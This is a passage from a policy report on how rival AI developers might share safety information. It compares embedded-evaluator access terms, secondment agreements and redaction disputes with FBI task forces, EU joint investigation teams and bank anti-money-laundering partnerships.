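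| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal code and documents | Internal tools and most safety-related information | Selected models, training data and records, for agreed questions and periods |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
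| Exclusions | Not spelled out publicly | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | No veto; METR may criticize Anthropic's redactions | OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

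Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and only METR is at the top, with much better terms than the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio does not yet have freedom to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider giving it more.

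OpenAI's November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

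An assessment's scope may matter even more than the list of approved staff. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce's lasts six weeks. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator with a similarly narrow task in June 2026 could have studied a model carefully and never heard that on-call staff had advised against stopping a test after an alert.

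Apollo did obtain some valuable terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If the point was important, readers would at least know that something was missing.

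Goodfire hardly fits the definition of an embedded evaluator. Its specialists will study how OpenAI's models work internally and help the company debug and improve them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This may be excellent safety work, but because Goodfire will help build the models it examines, the arrangement is closer to a joint project than an audit, and its reports are best read as coming from a collaborator.

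### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Companies worry that an evaluator will carry their methods to a competitor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reports that negotiators discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea is better because it would not affect what evaluators could learn, though it would require an organization such as METR to hire more people. Observers could make employees afraid to speak frankly, which is one reason to support METR's proposal for private interviews.

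Redactions are harder to agree on because a trade secret may also be the best evidence of danger. In November METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic's research, separate from the embedding program, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also help others go faster.

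McCandlish may well be right, but readers have to trust either Anthropic or METR on this. They would have more reason to trust METR if every embedding agreement let it say how much a redaction mattered, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Evaluators may still soften their wording to keep a developer's goodwill, or come to share its staff's views, and a contract can do little to prevent that.

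### A secondment agreement for Firm A's researcher

Because an agency would struggle to take in a company employee, suppose the contractor hosts the joint team. Firm A sends a researcher for three months, and the team also holds data from Firm B. Both firms, the contractor and the researcher would sign an agreement with these terms:

- The researcher will help find out whether both firms' models have the flaw and how to repair it. The posting ends after three months unless both firms extend it in writing.
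- Firm A will pay the researcher's usual salary. It will not base a bonus or promotion on anything the researcher learns about Firm B.
- The contractor's team leader will direct the work. Managers at Firm A may not assign tasks or ask for informal updates.
- The researcher may see Firm B's relevant test results. Firm B's engineer will search its training records and answer the team's specific questions about them.
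- The researcher may use Firm B's information only to find and repair the flaw. Any report to Firm A must be in writing, and Firm B has two working days to object to its own secrets being included.
- Each firm keeps what it brought. Both may use the tests and repairs that the team develops, without charge.
- The team leader can suspend the researcher's access immediately. Firm A will investigate any breach and tell Firm B the result.
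- Nothing in the agreement prevents the researcher from reporting a crime, making a report that the law requires or warning of immediate danger.
- At the end, the researcher will return all devices and files. For the next six months, the researcher may help repair Firm A's model but may not redesign that training stage for a new one.

Firm A will probably resist the last term most because it may need the same person to design its next model, as with a clean team. It could instead send a good tester and have the designer stay at Firm A and answer written questions. If the work requires the designer in person, Firm A has to decide whether three months of help is worth six months of restrictions. Firm B could agree to a shorter restriction period if its information will soon be out of date.

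Firm B's lawyers should also check for a residuals clause, a common term in technology contracts that lets people use any information they remember without notes. Such a clause would undo most of the use restriction.

A company that lends a researcher to a joint team may want a rival to promise not to hire that researcher. Such promises can violate antitrust law. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff, and the companies settled. A ban that covers only the people on the team and expires a few months after the secondment would be easier to defend than a general ban, because companies might not lend anyone without that protection.

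The agreement should also encourage people to admit accidents. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews them and praises staff who handle confidential material carefully (METR, 2026). If Firm A's researcher mentions one of Firm B's results in the wrong meeting, Firm B needs to know that day. The researcher is more likely to speak up if an honest mistake leads to correction rather than automatic dismissal.

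Suppose that in the fifth week the team confirms that Firm B's model has the flaw. The researcher also notices in the same test file that Firm B completes the training stage with half the computing power that Firm A uses. The researcher can report the flaw to Firm A once Firm B has had its chance to object, but must keep the computing figure secret. If Firm A finds a way to run that stage with less computing power a few months later, Firm B will suspect the researcher, and Firm A will struggle to prove that its engineers thought of it themselves. The contractor could have prevented this dispute by deleting the computing figures before it gave the team the file.

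## Joint task forces in policing and intelligence

The FBI owns everything its joint teams produce, which avoids many disputes about what borrowed investigators may take back to their own agencies. Police forces, prosecutors and intelligence agencies have lent each other staff for decades, and reviewers have examined three of their arrangements in some detail. In Joint Terrorism Task Forces (JTTFs), state and local officers work on terrorism cases under the FBI's command. In US fusion centers, which collect and analyze information about threats, agencies share an office but each directs its own staff. In the European Union's joint investigation teams, police and prosecutors from two or more countries sign an agreement that lets them exchange evidence without a formal request each time.

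| | JTTFs | Fusion centers | EU teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 4,000 members | 80 centers | 412 teams with EU support in 2025 |
| Legal basis | Federal law and presidential directives, plus an agreement with each agency | State and local authority; a federal statute provides for support | A 2002 EU decision or an international treaty, plus an agreement for each team |
| Clearance | Top Secret, with access to compartmented intelligence | Varies with the job, often Secret | No common clearance; national rules apply |
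| Who commands? | The FBI | Each agency commands its own staff | A leader from the country where the team is working |
| Who pays? | Home agencies pay salaries; the FBI pays for offices and equipment | State and local governments, with federal grants | Each country, with EU grants for some costs |

### How the FBI runs a task force

The FBI's New York office set up the first task force in 1980. There were 35 before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and 106 by 2008, when more than 600 state and local agencies contributed members, according to the FBI. Membership seems to have changed little since 2008, as Grey Dynamics, an intelligence company, also puts it at just over 4,000.

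The FBI's *Joint Terrorism Task Force Standard Memorandum of Understanding* sets out the terms for a police department that lends a detective. The department keeps paying the detective, approving leave and writing performance reviews, though the FBI may reimburse overtime. An FBI supervisor directs the casework, and the FBI can remove a detective who breaks its rules. The posting should last at least two years. City detectives normally have no federal powers, so the FBI has them deputized, which lets them enforce federal law anywhere in the country. They must also take a polygraph test focused on foreign spying. The FBI updated one public copy of these terms in February 2009, and later versions may differ.

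Information moves through the FBI supervisor. If a patrol officer reports something suspicious, the detective can bring it to the task force and write it up on an FBI form. The record then belongs to the FBI, and the detective needs the supervisor's approval to take it out of the office or show it to other police. The department also promises not to knowingly act on its own in any matter the task force is handling. This stops two agencies from following the same suspect or arresting each other's informants.

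### The officer who may not brief the chief

Suppose a detective on a task force reads a Top Secret report that someone may attack the city's main railway station. The police chief decides where to send patrols, but the detective cannot tell the chief about it unless the chief has the right clearance and the FBI supervisor approves that conversation.

The FBI's agreement tries to prevent this by requiring the local members' supervisors to get the same clearance as the members. In the early years, the FBI gave most police leaders a lower one. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Department of Justice's Terrorism Task Forces* (2005) found that the FBI had cleared 3,082 state and local police executives in the three years after September 2001, but 2,858 of them only to Secret. All 1,757 task force members it cleared received Top Secret. The FBI apparently chose the lower level for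 executives rather than resorting to it because of a backlog, since GAO found that it had cut its average time for a Top Secret clearance from 244 days to 36. A chief with a Secret clearance could therefore be barred from hearing what the department's own detective on the task force knew.

The FBI also briefs the heads of participating agencies at board meetings, held at least quarterly. At one meeting that the inspector general's staff attended, the FBI shared declassified information about the area. These briefings are useful for planning but too infrequent to warn of a threat to a railway station, so an FBI manager would have to call the chief directly.

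New York's police department had a better solution. It put a sergeant on every task force squad to supervise its detectives, and its lieutenants read CIA and NSA reports each day in the FBI's secure room. Officers with clearances could then pass a warning up to the police commissioner. But some detectives from the department's own intelligence unit could not attend an FBI meeting about a case they were working on, because they lacked access to compartmented intelligence. Police officials wanted the FBI to hold such meetings at the ordinary Top Secret level. One told the inspector general that vague warnings were not enough because "generic information only helps you make generic deployment decisions."

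A senior official in the FBI's New York office complained in turn that the office received none of the police department's intelligence, and that the department had refused an offer to place FBI agents in its intelligence unit. Both agencies were trying to prevent another attack on the city, but each wanted more intelligence from the other than it was willing to share. Such disputes can end a partnership, and a few cities have withdrawn their officers from task forces.

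If Firm A sends an engineer to a joint AI safety team that handles classified material, it should make sure that someone who can stop a release has the same level of clearance. Firm A should also agree with the agency beforehand on who can approve an urgent conversation between the engineer and that person, including at night.

### What the inspector general's review measured

The inspector general's staff interviewed officials, surveyed task force members in January 2004, read documents and watched meetings. Among Joint Terrorism Task Force members who gave an opinion, 86 percent found the meetings useful for preparing for terrorism. Among members from outside the FBI, 86 percent thought they made a worthwhile contribution, but only 62 percent agreed that they led investigations when appropriate.

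The management was weaker. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that, across the JTTFs and two related FBI task forces, about 40 percent of members had received no orientation and 75 percent had no performance measures. The FBI lacked signed agreements with some of the participating agencies. Many members also could not reach their home agency's databases from the FBI's offices and had to return to their home agency to run a search, which defeated much of the purpose of sharing an office.

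These results show that members valued the task forces, but not whether the task forces prevented any attacks. Members may also rate a task force more highly than non-members do. Police departments in remote areas, most of which had no member on a task force, were less satisfied with the information they received. The review is more than 20 years old, and the FBI may have fixed the computers since. But an AI team could easily repeat the mistake. Firm B's engineer would be of little use at the contractor's office without a secure connection to Firm B's training records.

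### Fusion centers

After 2001, states and large cities set up fusion centers to combine information that their police, fire and health departments held separately. Route Fifty's *Lawmakers advocate more funds for state fusion centers* (2023) explains that every state and territory has at least one, and that state or local governments own and run them. The U.S. Code section *Department of Homeland Security State, Local, and Regional Fusion Center Initiative* (2023) directs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to support them.

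A local officer might send the center a report of someone photographing a dam. An analyst there compares it with other records and sends a bulletin to police around the state. A DHS officer posted at the center may also draft a report for Washington. The center also passes federal warnings to local police. But its director cannot order the FBI or a city police department to investigate, so a good warning may lead to no action.

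Agencies that shared an office did not always share information either. When GAO surveyed 58 early centers, local managers complained that agencies sometimes released important data only to the federal staff stationed there, according to Government Technology. Officials at 43 centers had trouble finding staff. Funding was also uncertain. GAO's 2010 review, *Information Sharing*, reported that federal funds made up about 61 percent of the centers' budgets that year, but each state decided how much of its homeland security grant to give the centers.

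The harshest evaluation came from a Senate subcommittee in October 2012, after a two-year investigation. Its staff read more than 600 unclassified reports that DHS officers at the centers had drafted over about a year. DHS never published nearly a third of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy. The staff could not find any that had uncovered a terrorist plot. The subcommittee called the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely", as quoted by Charity & Security Network. DHS could not establish what the centers had cost, and its estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, according to Security Magazine.

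DHS replied that the investigation was out of date and had ignored the benefits to local governments. Dansky (2012) notes that the subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and praised the centers for their part in recent terrorism cases. The objection about local benefits was reasonable, because investigators who read only the reports sent to Washington would miss a warning that helped a sheriff. But the department had paid for those reports and could not show that they were worth much.

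GAO's *Information Sharing* (2014) seems far more favourable, with an average score of about 92 out of 100 for the centers' capabilities. The score mostly shows that centers had policies and procedures for handling information. A center can have excellent procedures and still distribute reports that nobody needs, so the Senate's finding and the score may both be right. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025) calls on DHS's intelligence office to improve its strategic oversight of the department's intelligence units.

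AI developers could make the same mistake by judging an exchange by how many warnings it circulates or how many companies have signed its rules. It would be more useful to count how often recipients tested a model because of a warning and how often they found something to fix.

### How evidence moves in an EU team

A French prosecutor who needs Dutch bank records would normally send a formal request to the Netherlands and wait. If the two countries have a joint investigation team, its Dutch member requests the records from the Dutch authorities as in a domestic case, then shares the records with the team. The 2002 EU law on these teams requires a specific purpose, a limited period that the countries can extend, and an agreement that lists the team's members, according to the European Parliament's *Police cooperation*.

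Under the law, members may use information they obtain for the investigation named in the agreement. To use it for a different crime, they generally need consent from the country where it became available, which is a form of originator control. They may also use it to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security.

Such an agreement works only if members may legally bring information from home. An early review of national laws, which Parltrack reproduces, found that only Latvia, Portugal and Sweden had directly adopted the rule allowing this. *Joint Investigation Teams* (2006), a study by outside researchers led by Rijken, followed some of the first attempts and found cooperation hard to direct even with a legal framework in place. Before Firm B joins an AI team, its lawyers should check whether its customer contracts allow it to hand over the test results it has promised.

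The teams have become much more common since then. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors cooperate, supported 412 teams in 2025, including 136 new ones, according to Agence Europe. Eurojust's *Joint investigation teams* reports that 199 received grants from a budget of €2.1 million, mostly for translation and equipment. That is only about €10,500 per team, because each country still pays its own investigators.

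### Do the EU teams work?

Eurojust's *Second JIT Evaluation Report* (2018) draws on 74 forms that investigators and prosecutors filled in between 2014 and 2017. In 68 cases, or 92 percent, they thought the joint investigation team had added value, and in 66 they said it had achieved its purpose. Defendants challenged the evidence from nine teams, and judges admitted it every time.

The 92 percent figure is much less reliable. Investigators judged their own work, and people whose team collapsed in an argument have little reason to fill in a form. Eurojust, which collected the answers, also promotes and funds the teams. Of the 74 forms, 36 came from only one side of a team, as did 66 of the 99 in Eurojust's *Third JIT Evaluation Report* (2020). The 2018 report warns against treating it as a comprehensive assessment. Participation remains low, with only 19 forms in the year before November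 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Investigation Teams (JITs)* (2026).

The forms are more useful for showing what goes wrong. Half of the 74 teams signed their agreement within three months of starting talks, but 15 took more than six months, even though most could start from a standard text. The hypothetical AI team would have finished its work by then, so developers and agencies need a standard agreement before an emergency.

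Adding partners also makes the work harder. Of the 74 teams, 58 involved only two countries. Eurojust's *Fifth JITs Evaluation Report*, the most recent evaluation, uses 67 forms from December 2022 to December 2024. It found that problems with exchanging evidence, coordinating investigators and agreeing on prosecutions were worse in teams with more than two countries. Seconded staff and regular meetings helped. In the same report, Riehle (2025) summarizes the reasons for not forming a team in cybercrime cases, including slow negotiations and national investigations at different stages.

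In a tax fraud case described in the third evaluation, prosecutors considered inviting all 28 countries then in the EU. They chose the three most relevant and sent the others ordinary requests, then invited another when investigators found new links to it. Firm A and Firm B could likewise start with the contractor, which already works for both, and bring in the agency's analyst when they have a specific question.

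Secure technology has taken longer than planned. In 30 of the 74 teams, members exchanged information partly through channels such as ordinary email. The EU has been building a platform that can transfer large files and log who handled each piece of evidence. The EU missed the legal deadline of December 7, 2025, and the new target was early 2026. The European Commission said users would rather wait for a complete and secure system than start with a partial one.

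### From "need to know" to "need to share"

Before the 2001 attacks, American agencies held pieces of information about the hijackers that nobody put together, partly because a CIA unit kept some of it from the FBI. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the need-to-know rule had made this failure more likely, and called for a culture of "need to share". People cannot ask for information they do not know exists, so the commission wanted whoever held it to ask who else could use it. Congress created a national system for sharing terrorism information in 2004, and the *HSGP Appendix* (2023), a federal grant document, calls the fusion centers its backbone.

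The change was never complete. JTTF members still have to show a need to know, and there is a serious argument for keeping the rule, because one dishonest or careless person can do more damage when everyone can read more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst, leaked more than 250,000 State Department cables. The department had put them on a military network partly so that other agencies could use them, and it cut the connection after the leak. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Air National Guard, was arrested for posting secret documents online. He had a security clearance, but his job didn't require him to read most of those documents.

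Agencies can reduce the damage without going back to the old secrecy. They can let staff see that a report exists but require approval to open it. They can also log every access and investigate unusually large downloads. A joint AI safety team should do all of this and also keep a fairly strict need-to-know rule. Unlike most people in government, every company engineer on the team has an employer that would profit from another member's secrets.

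### Promotion and joint duty

Better rules do not help much if ambitious people refuse to join a team. Managers who decide on promotions may forget an intelligence officer who spends two years at another agency. In May 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) made service in more than one agency, known as joint duty, a condition for senior posts. Government Executive's *Movin' On Up* (2006) described it as a step toward breaking up "fiefdoms". Under ODNI's *ICD 660*, a later directive, civilian officers must complete the minimum time and earn a successful performance rating, unless they get a waiver. ODNI's *What is the IC Civilian Joint Duty Program?* says that one posting is enough.

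The rule gives people a strong reason to go, though some may go only for the promotion. GAO's 2012 review, *Intelligence Community Personnel*, called for a clearer strategy and training requirements for the program. There is little public evidence on whether officers share more information after they return.

Nobody can impose joint duty on rival AI companies, because they have no common employer. A developer could still adopt the practice alone by counting a posting to a joint AI safety team toward promotion to senior safety jobs. The developer would have to reward engineers for their work on the team, not for anything they learned about a rival.

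### What changes when the members are competitors

Police agencies also compete for money, credit and informants. But New York's police do not lose business when the FBI solves a case, and Dutch bank records are just as useful to the Dutch after a French prosecutor has read them. A training method loses much of its value when a competitor learns it, so a joint AI safety team should probably expect worse arguments than those in New York.

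The FBI's ownership of all records would be the hardest feature to copy. Neither firm would let the other own the team's files, and an agency that owned them might have to release them or use them in an investigation. The EU arrangement suits rivals better because members contribute evidence for a stated purpose and need permission to use it for any other. The firms could also easily copy the practice of having the Dutch member collect Dutch records, since the secondment agreement already has Firm B's engineer search Firm B's own training records.

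A single commander would be valuable in an emergency like the one in July 2026, when staff at OpenAI saw alerts but let testing continue. The FBI can command a task force because federal law gives it the lead on terrorism, but no law gives anyone similar authority over two AI developers. The firms could agree to let the team leader stop the team's own tests. If the leader could also tell both firms to delay their next models, the arrangement would start to resemble the joint delay that worries competition lawyers.

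The police department's promise not to act alone would be dangerous in an AI agreement. It makes sense when an early arrest could ruin a larger investigation, but a firm that waited for the team's permission to repair its model would leave users exposed. Firm B should be free to start repairs as soon as it suspects its model is affected. The firms might still agree on when to publish details of the flaw, so that neither alerts attackers before the other is ready.

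## Financial-crime partnerships between competing banks and the state

Banks compete for customers, so their work with the police is a closer comparison for AI developers than a task force of public agencies alone. A money launderer who spreads cash across five banks may look unremarkable to each of them, and the police may know the launderer's name but not which banks to ask. FATF, which sets international standards against money laundering, counts at least 84 partnerships in which governments and financial firms try to solve this problem (*Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance*, 2026). Britain and Australia run two of the most developed. A Dutch venture that the banks set up themselves lasted only four years.

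### Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce

The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) started the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) as a pilot in 2015 with the Home Office, the City of London Police and the banking industry. It has grown from 12 member organizations to more than 200, including telecoms and technology companies.

British banks owe their customers a duty of confidentiality. A 1924 court decision allows exceptions, such as a duty to the public, but a bank that wrongly relies on one risks a lawsuit. JMLIT has a clearer legal basis in section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Information Sharing* (2026) explains that this section lets companies give the NCA information that helps it do its job, and lets the NCA pass the information on for the same purpose. Two banks that share information without the NCA cannot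 rely on section 7, as the UK government's *Impact Assessment Information Sharing* points out. In 2023 Parliament filled part of this gap by letting regulated firms warn one another about suspect customers without breaching confidentiality.

A police unit that wants the banks' help takes its case to a team at the National Crime Agency, which develops the request and authorises it under section 7. Vetted bank staff hear a confidential briefing and then search their banks' records. In the early design, described in slides from the BVI Financial Services Commission, investigators could reach up to 13 banks at once. The searches produce intelligence, and police who want bank records for use in court generally still need a court order.

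In 2023 British cybercrime investigators used JMLIT to look for the people behind Reveton, a program that locked victims' computers until they paid. Its makers supplied it to less skilled criminals. The FBI and the US Secret Service were also involved in the case. According to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*, the partnership helped the investigators find 11 new subjects and a previously unknown bank account. This led them to the real identities of several suspects, including Maksim Silnikau, a Belarusian who was then arrested in Spain and extradited to the United States.

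Bank staff who attend these briefings keep their ordinary jobs, so the rules on what they can take back to their banks matter. FATF reports that members may not pass JMLIT information beyond the private participants, although a bank may share it within its own worldwide group. The NCA has legal power to pass a bank's information to others but always seeks the bank's consent first, a voluntary form of originator control. Banks can also learn patterns to look for. After one British bank warned another about a customer under the 2023 law, the second bank wrote a new monitoring rule, which led to more than 80 further reports of suspicious activity during testing alone.

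Since July 2024, bank data scientists have also worked with police analysts in a team called Data Fusion, which is now permanent and based in the NCA. The team analyses account and transaction data from several banks, and is about the closest thing in British banking to a joint AI safety team.

### Australia's Fintel Alliance

AUSTRAC, which gathers Australia's financial intelligence and regulates the businesses that supply it, founded the Fintel Alliance in 2017. Banks second staff to the alliance's offices in Sydney and Melbourne, and a senior manager on loan from ANZ Bank helps lead its work with industry, according to AUSTRAC's *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025). The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis says staff need a security clearance to enter the Operations Hub, the room where members exchange and analyse intelligence.

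Members must obey privacy and secrecy laws when they share information. AUSTRAC used legal notices to obtain the data for its largest project. It collected records of every cash deposit under $10,000 from the country's four largest banks, more than 50 million data points. Larger deposits trigger an automatic report, so launderers try to stay below that amount. The banks' data scientists helped AUSTRAC choose which fields to collect. Analysts from AUSTRAC and the banks then searched the combined data in the same room and found major criminal networks within days, as described in AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance to expand after intelligence partnerships prove essential*.

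Banks can help with active investigations, as they did in a Western Australia Police case involving "cuckoo smurfing". In this scheme, a launderer keeps money that someone abroad is sending to Australia and has associates pay the recipient with dirty cash instead. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance* describes 1,879 cash deposits into 167 accounts, part of an attempt to move $5.4 million in six weeks. Analysts predicted where the next deposits would be made so that police could be ready. Police arrested five people and seized cash, drugs and firearms.

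Both partnerships rely largely on vetting members and limiting what they may use information for, and the UK partnership can also remove a member. These controls are probably enough for individual cases, because a list of suspected launderers is of little use to a bank's sales team. Banks have more reason to misuse pooled deposit records, since most of the depositors are innocent and a bank might learn which businesses use its competitor. Singapore has a stronger check, because its financial regulator can see everything that banks exchange on a platform called COSMIC and monitors whether they use it properly.

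### What the published results show

*Five years of growth in public-private financial information sharing to tackle crime*, published by the research initiative Future of Financial Intelligence Sharing (FFIS), gives the totals for JMLIT's first five years. The NCA has since published totals for the first ten.

| JMLIT totals since 2015 | By June 2020 | By July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases or operations supported | 750 | More than 1,200 |
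| Arrests | 210 | More than 419 |
| Assets seized or restrained | £56 million | More than £250 million |
| Suspect accounts identified | More than 5,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Alerts to the industry | 49 | More than 100 |

On these figures, assets per case rose from about £75,000 in the first five years to roughly £430,000 in the next five. JMLIT may have become better at choosing cases, but a few very large seizures could also explain the increase.

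The counts don't measure how much JMLIT added, because there is no comparison group. Detectives would have made some of the arrests anyway by approaching banks one at a time or going to court. A court may also return restrained assets, and a suspect account may belong to someone innocent. The counts are also hard to compare between countries. Hong Kong's taskforce identified 8,162 accounts in 108 cases, or about 76 per case, compared with about seven per case in JMLIT's early figures. The two were probably handling different kinds of crime or counting different things.

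If the National Crime Agency receives more suitable requests than it can handle, it could draw lots among the borderline ones, then compare arrests and confiscated assets in the cases it took and those it turned down. This would give a better measure of the effect of taking a case.

Outside research is encouraging but does not fill the gap. *Expanding the Capability of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships*, from the British think tank RUSI, credits partnerships with more and better reports of suspicious activity, and with supporting arrests and asset recovery. The 2020 FFIS study surveyed 23 partnerships, so it depends heavily on what they chose to report. The consultancy Oliver Wyman acknowledges in *Five years of growth* that it sponsored the study.

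FATF relied partly on a survey of governments, many of which run partnerships themselves. It concedes that results remain difficult to measure, as its Austrian example shows. FATF states that Austria's results almost doubled in the six months after a new group on shell companies began work. Freezing orders rose from 117 in 2025 to 181 by June 2026. But FATF also reports that the value of confiscation orders fell from €186 million to €18.2 million, and one of those values may be a misprint.

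### How the Dutch banks' venture ended

In July 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) as an independent company. They wanted to look for suspicious patterns across all their transactions, which numbered about 10 billion a year according to NL Times' *Dutch banks want to team up to fight money laundering*. In the pilot they pooled one year's transactions. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that they planned to share the names of suspect companies and build one screening model to replace five separate ones.

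The banks started before they had legal authority for the full plan. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) says they expected Dutch law to be amended. The government proposed a bill that would have let banks monitor transactions jointly, but the Dutch data protection authority warned that it would make mass surveillance possible. PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* objects that banks were turning from gatekeepers, who report what they notice, into investigators, and that investigating was the government's job.

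In February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL could not continue in its existing form under a new EU regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. That July the banks decided to wind it down and look for a model that the regulation would allow (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The regulation permits partnerships, but supervisors must first check their safeguards in consultation with data protection authorities.

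Four of the same banks belong to a Dutch taskforce on terrorist financing that has done much better than TMNL. Since 2017 its members have exchanged personal details of people linked to terrorism, under strict conditions and on the basis of the law on police data. The arrangement became permanent in 2019. The taskforce starts with particular suspects, whereas TMNL set out to screen payments by customers nobody suspected. AI developers should take the same care, because they could end up like TMNL if they built a large shared database in the hope that Congress would pass the July 2026 antitrust exemption.

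### Privacy, closed accounts and the banks outside

The most obvious objection to these partnerships is privacy. JMLIT can answer that it starts from a specific investigation, but Australia's cash-deposit project collected records mostly about people who had done nothing wrong. AUSTRAC can reply that it took only the fields it needed and that no single bank could have seen the networks. That is a reasonable defence of one project, but a weaker one for the near real-time access to consolidated financial data that AUSTRAC now plans. Canada has a stronger safeguard for sharing between companies, because its privacy commissioner must approve their code of practice before they exchange anything.

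Customers can also lose their accounts because of a suspicion they never hear about. FATF found that some banks in partnerships like JMLIT responded to an alert by dropping the customer when they could have managed the risk. In a British sample of six institutions, 65 percent of investigations that began with shared intelligence led to "positive risk management action". If that phrase includes closing accounts, wrongly closing an innocent customer's account would be counted as positive action.

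Closing accounts can also hurt investigations, because a real launderer may move to a bank that is not monitoring them. South Africa encourages banks to consult investigators before acting, and Singapore has issued guidance on managing risky customers without needless closures. The South African practice mainly protects investigations, however. Innocent customers still need someone to review the evidence and correct mistakes, even if the bank cannot explain its suspicion.

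Large banks may gain an advantage from belonging to these partnerships. AUSTRAC's chief executive decides whom to invite to the Fintel Alliance, and FATF lists market share among the usual reasons for choosing a member. A small bank outside the partnership may learn of a new type of fraud months after members do, and launderers whom the large banks reject may turn to it. JMLIT responds that it sends alerts to the wider industry, and its early slides specifically named smaller banks and building societies as intended readers. An alert can describe a pattern but usually cannot name the suspect. In May 2026, France went further by launching a register of suspicious account numbers that is available to banks and other payment companies generally.

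Euromoney's *JMLIT* raises the separate worry of "policy capture", that banks might escape tougher laws because the government needs their cooperation. The danger is real, but cooperation has not protected banks from enforcement in Australia. AUSTRAC took two early members of the Fintel Alliance, Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, to court over failures in their controls. Commonwealth Bank agreed to a penalty of A$700 million in 2018, and Westpac agreed to one of A$1.3 billion in 2020.

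### Customers' secrets and a company's own

Banks share information about third parties, while AI developers would mostly share facts about their own products. A bank that reports a launderer may have to explain why it missed earlier warnings, but the launderer is still the main culprit. If Firm A reports that its training process can switch off a model's safeguards, it exposes a problem with its own work and reveals something to rivals about how it builds models.

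British law also makes it an offence for a bank or other regulated firm not to report a suspicion of money laundering, and the authorities received 866,616 reports of suspicious activity in the 2025 reporting year. JMLIT therefore works with companies that already have to disclose much of what they suspect. AI developers have far narrower reporting duties, so a similar partnership among them would depend more on their goodwill. Legal protection against customers' lawsuits reassures banks, but it would do little for a developer that fears regulators or the loss of a trade secret.

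The comparison holds much better when AI companies face a common outside attacker. A developer that finds thousands of fraudulent accounts used to copy its model can describe them to a rival without admitting a defect in the model. An agency could collect such reports as the NCA does, with similar privacy rules and a way for wrongly accused customers to get their accounts back.

JMLIT's way of asking questions could also help with Firm A's flaw. The agency could ask each developer privately whether a certain kind of input disables its model's safeguards. Firm B would run the test itself and answer only the agency, so its training records would never leave the company. Before asking, the agency would have to decide whether it could describe the input without exposing its source. Firm B would also want a written promise about how the agency could use the answer, because by answering "yes" it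 would be admitting that its own model has the flaw.

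## Team identity and cooperation between rival groups

The agency can promise Firm B in writing how it will use the firm's answer, but a promise cannot make Firm B's engineer mention an odd detail that nobody has asked about. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed such details from each other in July 2026. People volunteer them more readily to colleagues they think of as "us". Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested ways to get members of different groups to see each other this way, though mostly with children and students who had no trade secrets to protect.

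### Identity, trust and incentives

People draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to. This is the central idea of social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. *Identity Asymmetries* (Mell, DeChurch and colleagues, 2020) quotes Tajfel's definition, in which a social identity involves knowing that one belongs to a group and attaching value and emotion to belonging. Even a trivial group can produce favouritism. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they had been grouped by, for example, which of two painters they preferred. The boys then tended to award more money to anonymous members of their own group.

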